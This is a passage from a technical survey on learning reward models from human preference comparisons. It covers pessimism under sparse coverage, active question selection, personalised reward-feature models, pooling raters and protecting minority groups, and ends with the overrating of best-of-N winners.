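Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a similar example, in which the single answer misleads with probability 27%, and explain when more data would help. If one comparison in a thousand always involves C, a million comparisons include about a thousand about C, and maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards. They prove that the problem persists in a sequence of cases where the expected number of answers about the third option stays at one as the data grow, and compare this to having roughly as many unknowns as answers. Partial feedback from a single stakeholder is often this sparse. Fifty answers spread over 600 action–outcome pairs leave most pairs with no answer and many others with one. If twenty options are each as poor as C and each has one answer against B, the chance that at least one of them wins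 its comparison is 88%.

### A counterexample with four options

The 2023 paper has a sharper example, in which people never compare the best option with any other. The four options have two relevant features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A third feature is zero for every option and is included only to satisfy a normalisation.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
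| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ reveal the second weight, since those options differ only in the second feature. Only the one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ gives information about the first weight. In that comparison, the stakeholder prefers $a_2$, the worse option, with probability 27%. When this happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive. This raises the estimated rewards of both $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the system picks one of them and loses at least 1 compared with $a_4$.

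Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every sample size. They multiply 0.26 by one half, to allow for unlucky answers about the first pair, and by the loss of 1. The theorem covers any $n$ above 1, but the printed proof needs $n$ above 500. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, partly fill this gap. In these simulations, the error in the semi-norm fell as the theory predicts, but the choices stayed bad.

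### Pessimism

The alternative that Zhu and colleagues analyse is called pessimism. It uses the same learned weights but takes account of how uncertain each option's score is. It has three steps:

1. Build a confidence set of all weight vectors $\beta$ whose distance from $\hat\beta$, measured by $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$, is at most the right-hand side of the error bound. Call this radius $f$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the set contains the true weights.
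2. Score each policy (a rule that assigns an option to every context) by the lowest average reward that any $\beta$ in the set gives it. Measure this reward relative to a fixed reference, because comparisons have no zero point.
3. Choose the policy with the highest of these worst-case scores.

For a single decision, with $\phi_0$ for the features of the reference, the score in the second step is

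$$\hat\beta^\top(\phi(a)-\phi_0)-f\,\Lambda(a),\qquad \Lambda(a)=\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi(a)-\phi_0)\big\|_2 ,$$

ignoring the limit on the length of the weights. The first part is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty proportional to the coverage coefficient $\Lambda(a)$, which is large when few comparisons probe the difference between option $a$ and the reference.

If B is the reference in the earlier example with A, B and C, and C has won its one comparison, the coefficient is 1.0 for A and $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$ for C. A radius of 0.2 is wide enough to include the true rewards if the estimate for A and B is typically accurate. With that radius, A scores $0.4-0.2=0.2$, B scores 0 and C scores $3-6.3=-3.3$, so the system picks A.

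The regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times $f\,\Lambda(\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the target reward and $\Lambda(\pi^*)$ is computed from its features averaged over contexts. The proof splits the regret into three parts. The first is the gap between the true reward of $\pi^*$ and its worst-case score. The second is the worst-case score of $\pi^*$ minus that of the chosen policy, which cannot be positive because the system chose the policy with the highest worst-case score. The third is the amount by which the chosen policy's worst-case score exceeds its true reward, which cannot be positive if the true weights are in the set. So only the first part can cause regret, and it depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The bound holds however poorly the data cover bad options. A system that maximises the plain estimate lacks this guarantee,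 because any poorly covered option may get the highest estimate by chance.

In the four-option example with $a_3$ as the reference, the best option $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ by (0, 1). $a_1$ differs from $a_2$ in the same way, and that pair has $n-1$ answers. The coefficient of $a_4$ is therefore close to 1 although nobody judged $a_4$, and regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The coefficients of $a_1$ and $a_2$ grow like $\sqrt{n}$, which cancels the shrinking radius and keeps their penalties large.

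No other method can do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues show that every method has regret of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem with a coefficient of at most $\Lambda$.

### What caution costs

Pessimism protects against poorly covered options that are bad, but it also avoids ones that are good. Suppose C beats B 90% of the time. C then probably wins its one comparison, which produces the same data as the unlucky case above, so the system again picks A, this time for a loss of 1.8. Because the data are the same in both cases, no rule can choose correctly in both. A pessimistic rule would put a newly opened food pantry at a disadvantage if it differed from the familiar recipients in ways nobody had compared.

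The result also depends on which option is the reference. If C were the reference in the example, it would score 0, and A and B would both get a heavy penalty for being poorly compared with it, so the "pessimistic" choice would be C. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb. In their four-option example that is $a_2$, the worst option. Only $a_1$ is well covered relative to $a_2$, so the system would pick one of these two whatever the single answer was, and would lose about 1 every time. Maximum likelihood loses that much only about 27% of the time. The reference should therefore be something the stakeholders could accept as a fallback, such as current practice. Choosing it takes judgement, because the comparison counts don't show what stakeholders would accept.

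Another practical difficulty is that the radius can be too large. With $c=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and differences of up to 3, the formula gives a radius of about 1.7 for the thousand answers in the example. That would push A's score below zero, so the system would stay with B, although 999 answers show that A is better. A would come out ahead only after about 18,000 answers. Engineers who use pessimism will probably tune the radius instead, and then the theorem no longer guarantees the stated probability $1-\delta$.

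The three steps may not be directly computable for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including a penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour. Their later method, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the recorded answers with the model's own predicted probabilities during training. The predictions for pairs with many answers still end up near the truth, while pairs with only one or two answers have little effect on the model.

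### Moving from the sample to the cases in use

A simpler rule covers any reward model, linear or not. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of case $z$ in the sample, $q(z)$ its probability when the model is in use, and $e(z)\ge 0$ the model's error on it. If no case is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in the sample, so that $q(z)\le K\,p(z)$, then

$$\sum_z q(z)\,e(z)\;\le\;K\sum_z p(z)\,e(z).$$

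If no case is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in the sample, the expected error grows by at most a factor of $K$. Suppose small businesses make up 10% of the loan cases a regulator judged but 40% of the cases in use, and the mix of cases within each group stays the same. Then $K=4$, and an expected error of 0.04 can rise to at most 0.16. It reaches 0.16 if the model has an error of 0.4 on small businesses and none on other cases. If the system always faces one case that had probability $p$ in the sample, then $K=1/p$, and an average error of $\epsilon$ allows an error of up to $\epsilon/p$ on that case. If a case occurs in use but never in the sample, no finite $K$ exists. The sample average doesn't include that case, so its error can be anything.

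The rule also explains the coefficients in the earlier example. Mean squared error grows by at most a factor of $K$, so its square root grows by at most $\sqrt{K}$. The comparison of C with B made up 1/1000 of the sample, so a decision that depends entirely on it has $K=1000$. This is why pessimism multiplied C's penalty by $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a regret bound for each of many people with separate reward models, and each bound contains that person's own coverage coefficient. When the reference is one of the distributions that supplied the comparisons, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio between how often the person's target policy produces a result and how often the sample contains it. Two people who answer the same 50 questions can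 therefore get very different guarantees. If the sample contains many options that suit the first person and few that suit the second, the second person's bound is looser. In a maximin decision that uses pessimistic scores, one person whose answers cover the alternatives poorly can keep the whole group at the reference option.

Some systems keep $K$ small by design. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that are penalised for departing from a reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy makes no reply more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as the reference policy does, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The factor is 2.7 for $\eta=1$ and 148 for $\eta=5$. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that a system can then use the plain estimates without pessimism, provided the data cover the best penalised policy.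 This is consistent with the four-option example, because the system there could put all its weight on one option. But the guarantee concerns reward minus the penalty, so a policy can satisfy it and still miss an excellent reply that the reference policy almost never gives. A weaker penalty also lets optimisation shift the cases in use further.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A few well-chosen comparisons can reduce the risk of a wrong ranking more than a large number of routine ones. In the example with A, B and C, nine more comparisons of C with B would bring the total to ten, and C would have to win at least six to rank first. If C's true chance of beating B is 10%, the probability of that is less than 1 in 5,000. A million more comparisons of A with B instead would leave the risk at one in ten. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states more generally that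 learning from a fixed dataset depends on the dataset already containing diverse and informative comparisons, which is hard to ensure in practice.

Zhu and colleagues describe a direct way to look for gaps. The engineer computes $\|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$ for each pair the stakeholder could judge and asks about the pair with the largest value. In the example this is C against A, closely followed by C against B. Statisticians have long used similar principles to plan whole sets of questions. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair, and a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence set. Splitting the thousand questions evenly between the two pairs in the example would have lowered C's coefficient from 31.6 to 1.4 and raised A's only from 1.0 to 1.4.

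Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these designs account only for the width of the uncertainty. Suppose the estimated reward difference lies between 0.5 and 4.5 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first interval is eight times as wide, but the sign of the difference is already clear, so Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. Their method divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward difference and concentrates on the pairs with the largest ratios. They report that it needs fewer answers than existing methods on both real and synthetic data.

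Whether to ask about near-ties depends on what the model is for. Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred option in every pair, and they argue that a reward model should do more than identify the best option. If the aim is low regret, a mistake on the second pair adds at most 0.3 to the regret, and it may be better to ask about an option that could be very good or very bad.

Asking for rankings also widens coverage, because each ranking compares several pairs of options. Zhu and colleagues show that treating these pairs as separate comparisons when fitting the model still works, with $n$ counting rankings rather than pairs, although fitting each ranking as a whole is more precise in large samples. They note that people struggle to compare many options at once, and cite a recommendation to use no more than seven.

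The error bound above holds for any list of questions fixed in advance, but a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers needs a different proof. Questions chosen for coverage give a distorted estimate of accuracy in everyday use, so engineers still need a separate test set drawn from that use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of questions and annotators as a problem of allocating a limited budget. It cautions that many of the methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

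### What only assumptions about structure can supply

An option may go untested because its outcome is too unfamiliar for people to judge, or because there are too many combinations to ask about. Without further assumptions, the data then can't show how good that option is. For systems that learn from recorded rewards, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that if the best policy uses an action that the data never contain, no algorithm can guarantee better results than the policy that produced the data.

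This limit did not apply to option $a_4$ because its reward followed from the linear rule. Even without features, the Bradley–Terry model lets the system infer some untested comparisons. If people compare A with B and B with C, the two reward differences add up to the difference between A and C. This works whenever a chain of comparisons connects the options. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, adding the same constant to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the predicted answers to those comparisons, so the system cannot know which pair is better. One comparison between the pairs would connect them, but the estimated difference between the pairs would then depend on that one answer.

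Guarantees for richer model classes rest on weaker assumptions but are themselves weaker. When Zhu and colleagues allow rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, their error bound gains a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows, and they leave open how to remove it. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) obtain a guarantee for general classes of reward function by estimating the reward with maximum likelihood and optimising for the worst case over a confidence set. It requires the data to cover the policy the system is trying to match, and they prove that some such requirement is unavoidable.

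Pessimism does not protect against a wrong assumption about structure, because the confidence set contains only functions from the assumed class. Suppose the second feature in the four-option example is worth 0.1 when the first is present and −2 when it is absent, an interaction like the one between poverty and waiting time in the food example. The comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ would not change. Every linear rule that fits them gives $a_4$ a small advantage over $a_3$, so with enough answers the pessimistic system would choose $a_4$ and lose 2. Only a comparison that includes $a_4$ could reveal the mistake, but the coverage coefficient is about 1 and so does not indicate that one is needed.

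## Pooling many raters: what more people and more answers each contribute

One person's fifty answers leave most options untested, but other people may have judged some of those options. If people's preferences have enough in common, a system can use everyone's answers to learn which features of an option matter, and one person's answers to learn how much each feature matters to that person. More raters then improve the shared part of the model, and more answers from one rater improve that rater's own part. Most bounds for such models average over people, so the model of one member can be bad even when the guarantee for the group is good.

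### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a reward-feature model. For person $h$, the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top w_h .$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network that turns the prompt and response into $d$ numbers, the reward features. All raters share this network, but each rater $h$ has their own $d$ weights, $w_h$. The food-rescue researchers found their eight features through interviews. A reward-feature model instead learns its features from comparisons, so raters don't have to explain what they care about.

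Engineers train the network and all the raters' weights together by minimising the log loss. They need to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not who the rater is. To adapt the model to a new person, they freeze the network and fit only that person's weights. Suppose there are two features, and one response scores 1 higher than its rival on the first and 2 lower on the second. The new person prefers that response with probability $\sigma(w_1-2w_2)$. Each answer supplies feature differences like these, and fitting the weights to the answers is logistic regression, which has no local minima other than global ones. Training the features jointly with the weights is harder. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) propose the same architecture in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and point out that joint training has many local minima, so the result can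 depend on the starting point.

Sharing features saves data because it reduces the number of unknowns per person. For linear models, Park and colleagues count $md$ weights when $m$ people have separate models with $d$ known inputs. If $k$ shared features, each a weighted sum of the inputs, are enough for everyone, the group needs $dk$ numbers to define the features and $mk$ personal weights. Suppose each of the 23 participants had given 50 answers for the food-rescue rule with 36 weights. With separate models, the scale of the estimation error would be $\sqrt{36/50}=0.85$. With three shared features, there would be $36\times3+23\times3=177$ unknowns and 1,150 answers, and the scale would fall to 0.39, about the same as for the simple linear rule with eight weights. If three features can't express what all 23 participants want, however, the model reduces estimation error but adds approximation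 error.

The learned weights are a poor guide to a person's priorities. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each feature as a criterion people use and each weight as how much a person values it, but Shenfeld and colleagues note that the split between features and weights is not unique. Suppose someone has weights of 1 on both $f_1$ and $f_2$, so their reward is $f_1+f_2$. Another training run could produce the features $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$, with weights of 1 and 0 for this person. Both models make identical predictions for everyone, but reading the weights as priorities would mean that this person cares equally about two things under the first model and about only one under the second.

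### New cases and new people

A model can generalise to new cases for the raters in its training data, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. It can also generalise to people who never gave training data, which they call inter-user generalisation. Their Proposition 1 concerns new people. It considers a fixed prediction rule $c$, which takes the person as one of its inputs, and a sample of $m$ people who each judge $n$ cases. $L_S(c)$ is the rule's average loss on this sample, and $L_{\mathcal D}(c)$ is its expected loss for a new person and a new case from the same population. Except with probability $\delta$, these two losses differ by no more than

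$$\epsilon(g)=\frac{g}{3m}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{g}{3m}\right)^2+\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{n}+v_{\text{between}}\right)}\,.$$

The terms are:

- $g=\ln(2/\delta)$, which grows as the accepted risk $\delta$ falls and equals 3.69 for $\delta=0.05$
- $v_{\text{within}}$, the within-person variance: how much the loss varies from case to case for the same person, averaged over people
- $v_{\text{between}}$, the between-person variance: how much people's average losses differ from one another

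The proof treats each person's average loss as a single observation. Two answers from the same person are not independent draws from the population, because both depend on who that person is. One person's average over $n$ answers has variance $v_{\text{within}}/n+v_{\text{between}}$, and extra answers shrink only the first term. Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but uses the variance, then gives the bound for $m$ such observations.

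The bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1. In this example, the loss is 1 for each wrongly predicted answer, the within-person variance is 0.04 and the between-person variance is 0.01. A model would have these variances if it predicted every answer correctly for 78% of people and got 24% of answers wrong for each of the others. The table shows what the bound gives for a total of 10,000 answers at $\delta=0.05$.

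| People | Answers each | Bound | Bound with unlimited answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,333 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With 100 people, 100 answers each already bring the bound almost to its limit. About 260 people answering one question each would give the same bound as those 10,000 answers.

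Barreto and colleagues cap their log loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, so whether a gap of 0.04 is small depends on the cap. If the cap is 10, a model that guesses, giving every choice a probability of 50%, has a rescaled loss of only 0.07. A gap of 0.04 would be more than half of that, though the variances would probably be smaller on that scale too.

For a fixed budget of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different person. This works for testing a finished rule, but a reward-feature model cannot learn a new person's weights from one answer. To extend the bound to such a model, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the rule. The rule takes a few answers from each person, fits that person's weights, and then predicts their other answers. The adaptation answers use up a fixed number of answers per person. If each person gives 30 of them and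 the variances stay the same, a budget of 10,000 answers gives the lowest bound, 0.026, when about 250 people each give roughly ten more.

### Three named stakeholders

With three people, the bound is about 0.85 however many questions they answer, so it barely constrains a loss that cannot exceed 1. This is partly due to the inequality itself, which would still give 0.82 if the between-person variance were zero. Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.26 from the same variances, but it requires knowing the between-person variance, and three people are far too few to estimate it.

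A system that decides for a bank and a regulator needs to predict how these two bodies would judge new cases. It doesn't need this guarantee, because it will never have to serve a random new regulator. For one known stakeholder, the between-person variance drops out of the formula, and $m$ is the number of that stakeholder's answers. If three stakeholders each have a within-person variance of 0.04, 3,333 answers apiece give a bound of 0.011 for all three together, and 50 answers apiece give 0.13. These figures apply to fixed models tested on fresh answers, and they assume that new cases resemble those in the sample.

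Loan applicants differ from the bank and the regulator because each new decision may involve a new applicant. If the system trains one reward model for "the applicant" on three people's answers, the guarantee for known raters covers only those three. The system would need answers from hundreds of applicants, even if one bank and one regulator are enough for the other two roles.

### When training chooses the model

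Proposition 1 applies to a rule that somebody fixed before seeing the answers. Proposition 2 covers a rule that training selects. Let $\mathcal C$ be the class of rules, $c^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss and $\tilde c$ the one with the lowest loss on the sample. Except with probability $\delta$,

$$L_{\mathcal D}(\tilde c)-L_{\mathcal D}(c^*)\le 2\inf_\alpha\big[\epsilon(g_\alpha)+2\alpha\big].$$

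The left-hand side is the estimation error, since $L_{\mathcal D}(c^*)$ is the lowest loss that any rule in the class can reach. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the formula from Proposition 1, with $g_\alpha=\ln(2|\mathcal C_\alpha|/\delta)$ in place of $g$ and the variances taken from the rule in the class whose loss varies most. $|\mathcal C_\alpha|$ is the covering number, where two rules count as close if their losses differ by at most $\alpha$ on every case. A coarser cover has fewer members but a larger $2\alpha$ term, and the infimum gives the best trade-off. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason as in the finite-class bound.

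With a million candidate rules and the same variances as before, the bound on the estimation error is 0.28 for 100 people with 100 answers each and 0.028 for 10,000 people with one answer each. Choosing between more people and more answers per person therefore matters at least as much for a learned rule as for a fixed one.

Without shared structure, the bound is useless. The only general limit that Barreto and colleagues give for the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to the product of the population size, the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 people, one prompt, 20 responses and $\alpha=0.1$, this limit is about 920,000, and the bound would fall below 1 only after more than a million draws from the population. Shared features can reduce the covering number because people no longer differ in arbitrary ways.

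Proposition 2 also shows when personal models are useful. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other, a system that always gives the majority's choice gives 49% of people the reply they like less. A system that can tailor its reply to each user can satisfy everyone, so the lowest achievable loss falls. If everyone has the same preferences, personal models don't lower that loss, and the larger class of models only makes the best rule harder to find.

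### Tests with constructed raters

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on the prompts and responses in UltraFeedback, with 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. They replaced the dataset's original ratings with those of synthetic users. They wrote programs to compute 13 features of a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic user either likes or dislikes each feature, which makes $2^{13}=8{,}192$ possible users. A user always prefers the response with the higher total. The reward-feature model had no access to the 13 features and had to learn its own.

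The team then measured how well the model predicted the choices of 500 new users. Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. The model adapted well with 30 answers from a new user, and further answers helped only slightly. With ten answers, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of choices correctly. This is a respectable result because ten answers can form at most 1,024 patterns, too few to distinguish all 8,192 users. Two general-purpose chatbots from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten answers as examples in their prompt.

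In the most useful comparison, a model learned its features from answers that weren't labelled by rater. Engineers then adapted its final layer to each new user, but it did no better than a model with no adaptation. A plausible reason is that opposing preferences cancel in pooled data. If half the raters like long responses and half dislike them, training does little to make the network represent length. Developers who discard rater labels may therefore be unable to personalise a model later, even if new users answer their questions.

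These experiments make the task easier than it would be with real people. Every synthetic user follows a linear rule on the same 13 features, never gives contradictory answers, and cares about each feature equally strongly. New users come from the same distribution as the training raters, so none has a criterion missing from the training data. Each user's rule also defines what that user cares about, so the feedback always matches the user's priorities.

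In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models, which companies and researchers had trained on human preferences, as raters. They used eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. In each round, one reward model played the new user and gave 50 answers, and the others supplied the training data. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most rounds. But the team had removed every example on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, so the test cases contained more disagreement than ordinary use would. Each rater was also an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individual people, which is possible, but individuals are also less consistent than a fixed program. Other studies tested real people. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their personalised answers won 67% of comparisons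 with GPT-4o's default answers in human evaluations, and the PRISM-X study asked its participants again after two years.

### How one person's error hides in the average

Park and colleagues begin their analysis of shared features with a result that needs no assumption about how people differ. Write $e_i$ for the error in the predicted reward difference between two options for person $i$. If $m$ people give $n$ answers each, then with high probability

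$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[e_i^2\big]\le\frac{c\,\kappa^2\ln(\mathcal N/\delta)}{mn}.$$

$\mathcal N$ measures the size of the model class, much as a covering number does, $c$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ grows with the strongest preference the model allows. The denominator contains all $mn$ answers, but the left-hand side is an average over people, so the bound doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits from the pooled data. If the average squared error for 100 people is 0.01, everyone could have a squared error of 0.01, or 99 people could have none and one person a squared error of 1. For that person, the model could give a probability of 73% to a choice whose true probability is 50%.

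Bounding the error for one particular person requires multiplying the right-hand side by $m$, which cancels the $m$ in the denominator. So the regret bound that Park and colleagues derive from this result for each individual doesn't improve as more people join. It can even get worse, because each new person adds $k$ weights to the model class, which increases $\ln\mathcal N$.

Training on the group's average error also does little to correct the model for an unusual person. In a group of 100 people with two shared features, 99 might care only about the first and one only about the second, all with weights of length one. If the learned version of the second feature has a mean squared error of 1, the group average rises by only 0.01. If the group were split evenly, the same error would raise the average by 0.5. With that even split, an average of 0.01 would guarantee an error of at most 0.02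 in the second feature, both for the people who already care about it and for anyone who joins later.

The diversity condition rules out the lopsided case. It requires that for every direction $u$ of length one in the space of weights,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(u^\top\theta_i\big)^2\ge c'\,\frac{m}{k},$$

where $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s true weight vector and $c'$ is a constant. If everyone's weights have length one and spread evenly over the $k$ directions, each direction gets exactly $m/k$. In the example, $m/k$ is 50. The even split reaches 50 in both directions, whereas the lopsided group has only 1 in the second, and adding more people who care about the first feature won't change that. What counts is how many people care about each feature, so a large group of similar raters can be worse than a smaller mixed one.

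Under this condition and two technical ones, Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for a new person who also gives $n$ answers. The technical conditions are that feature sets which predict almost equally well are nearly the same up to a rotation, and that the sample is large enough to show how the features vary together. Leaving out constants, factors for the strength of preferences and a small regularisation term, the regret is at most

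$$C\sqrt{\underbrace{\frac{k\ln(\mathcal N/\delta)}{mn}}_{\text{shared features}}+\underbrace{\frac{k+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{personal weights}}}\,,$$

where $C$ is the new person's own coverage coefficient. More raters reduce the error in the features, but only the new person's answers reduce the error in the weights. Park and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can reduce a person's regret below the order of $C\sqrt{k/n}$, however many other people take part. Their own bound is looser than this by a factor of about $\sqrt k$ for linear features.

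Engineers cannot check the diversity condition directly, because it concerns people's true weights. It also covers only features that somebody in the training group cares about. If a new food-bank volunteer cares whether a recipient can refrigerate meat and no earlier rater did, the shared features may not include refrigeration. In that case, more answers from the volunteer would not help, because the frozen features cannot represent the preference.

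### Few-shot guarantees

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts personal models further. It learns a small number $K$ of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences, and describes each person as a mixture of them. The mixture weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the version the paper analyses, each prototype is an ideal point in a learned space, a person's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and options closer to that point score higher.

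For known raters, the bound implies that each person needs a number of answers proportional to $K$ once there are enough people, compared with the full dimension $D$ of the data in earlier work. For new people, it puts the excess loss at no more than the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} .$$

Here too, the shared part of the bound shrinks as the number of people $m$ grows, and the personal part shrinks as the new person's number of answers $n$ grows. The shared part does not shrink when the training raters answer more questions, which agrees with the limit in Proposition 1.

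The second term explains why a few answers can be enough. With two prototypes and 20 answers, $\sqrt{K/n}$ is 0.32, compared with 1.3 for a model that must learn 32 separate weights. But the first term depends on $D^2$, which is about 590,000 for inputs with 768 numbers, a common size for a language model's output. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee until there are more than that many raters. It also assumes that people compare random options spread evenly in all directions, which removes the problem of coverage. Its guarantee is an average over new people, so a system could satisfy it and still fail a few of them completely.

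Chen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. With ten answers from each new person, it predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with 92.8% for known raters. An earlier personalised method predicted about 55% for new people. But the preferences in this dataset are artificial, because the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. The model only had to work out which of the two groups a person belonged to, and in principle one noiseless answer is enough to do that.

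On Pick-a-Pic, a real dataset of image preferences, the method could beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, so the result is little evidence that it captures disagreement. Chen and colleagues think such datasets may contain little disagreement because their collectors gave raters strict rules. When raters apply such rules, their answers reflect the rules rather than their own preferences, and pooling more of these raters cannot recover those preferences.

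They also acknowledge that the method doesn't generalise to people whose preferences aren't a mixture of the learned prototypes. Suppose one prototype values short travel times a little and the other values them a lot. No mixture of the two describes someone who prefers distant recipients because those recipients get fewer donations. A reward-feature model could represent this person with a negative weight if it had learned travel time as a feature. The restriction to mixtures does reduce the number of answers needed from people whose preferences a mixture can describe.

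### Minorities with few answers

When people give too few answers to train a model for each person, a system can sort them into clusters and train one model per cluster, a method Park and colleagues analyse. Using more clusters matches people's preferences better but leaves fewer answers per cluster. In their error bound, the part due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of answers per person, so halving it takes sixteen times as many answers.

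A small group's model may also be inaccurate if it can learn only from that group's members. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) compares separate group models with models that share features. Both methods then train a chatbot to raise the reward of the worst-off group, so an error in the minority's model can weaken the protection this is meant to provide. With separate models, a group's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of answers from that group, whereas with shared features it shrinks with the square root of the number from all groups. If a minority supplied 100 of 10,000 answers, sharing would make its bound about ten times smaller.

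This bound cannot be right for very small groups. As printed, it guarantees the same accuracy for a group that gave one answer as for a group that gave thousands, but a single noisy answer cannot determine how a group weights the shared features. A correct bound would need a second term that depends on the group's own answers, like the term for personal weights in Park and colleagues' result.

The experiments used two artificial groups per task. For film reviews, the majority preferred short texts and the minority mostly positive ones. For school mathematics, the majority mainly valued brevity and the minority mainly valued guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained chatbots' answers. A chatbot trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

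| Minority's share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. The separate models' mathematics score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%, which suggests results vary between training runs by more than the reported margins of a few thousandths.

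The bound does not explain these gains either. Each task had two groups and at least two shared features, so each group could have a feature to itself. For the linear models in the theory, the shared class then contains every pair of reward functions that two separate models could have, so maximum likelihood chooses the same pair either way. Barreto and colleagues warn that a shared model with too many features can turn into a set of independent ones. The improvement therefore probably comes from how the networks were trained. A stricter test would have many groups and fewer features than groups.

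All these results assume that people answer sincerely, but a rule that protects the worst-off gives them a reason to lie. Park and colleagues describe a group in which everyone but one person gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 80%. The remaining person gives A 60% and B 40%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone assigns to each answer and rescales the two to add up to 1, so sincere reports give A one third. If the remaining person claims to favour A by 87% to 13%, A ends up with 60%, which matches that person's true opinion. The same lie works in a group of ten or ten thousand. Park and colleagues propose charging each person for the harm that their report does to the others. This makes honesty the best strategy, but the organisation must be able to impose such charges on its raters.

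## Choosing the highest-scoring answer with a learned reward model

Systems often use a reward model to pick one answer from N candidates, a method called best-of-N. For example, a chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model scores each one for the user, and the chatbot shows the user the reply with the highest score. A generalisation bound limits the reward model's average error over all the replies the chatbot might draft, but the error on the highest-scoring replies, which are the only ones the user sees, can be much larger.

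### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 40 candidates are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A randomly picked candidate's score is right on average, but the highest score belongs to the candidate with the largest error. The largest of 40 standard normal draws is 2.16 on average, so the highest score is too high by about 0.22 on average. With 1,000 candidates, it is too high by about 0.32.

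The generalisation bound applies to the distribution of candidates that the chatbot drafts. Selecting the highest-scoring of 40 candidates changes that distribution, and the winner scores highest partly because the reward model overrated it. More feedback of the same kind shrinks the model's errors, but the highest score still tends to go to an overrated candidate.

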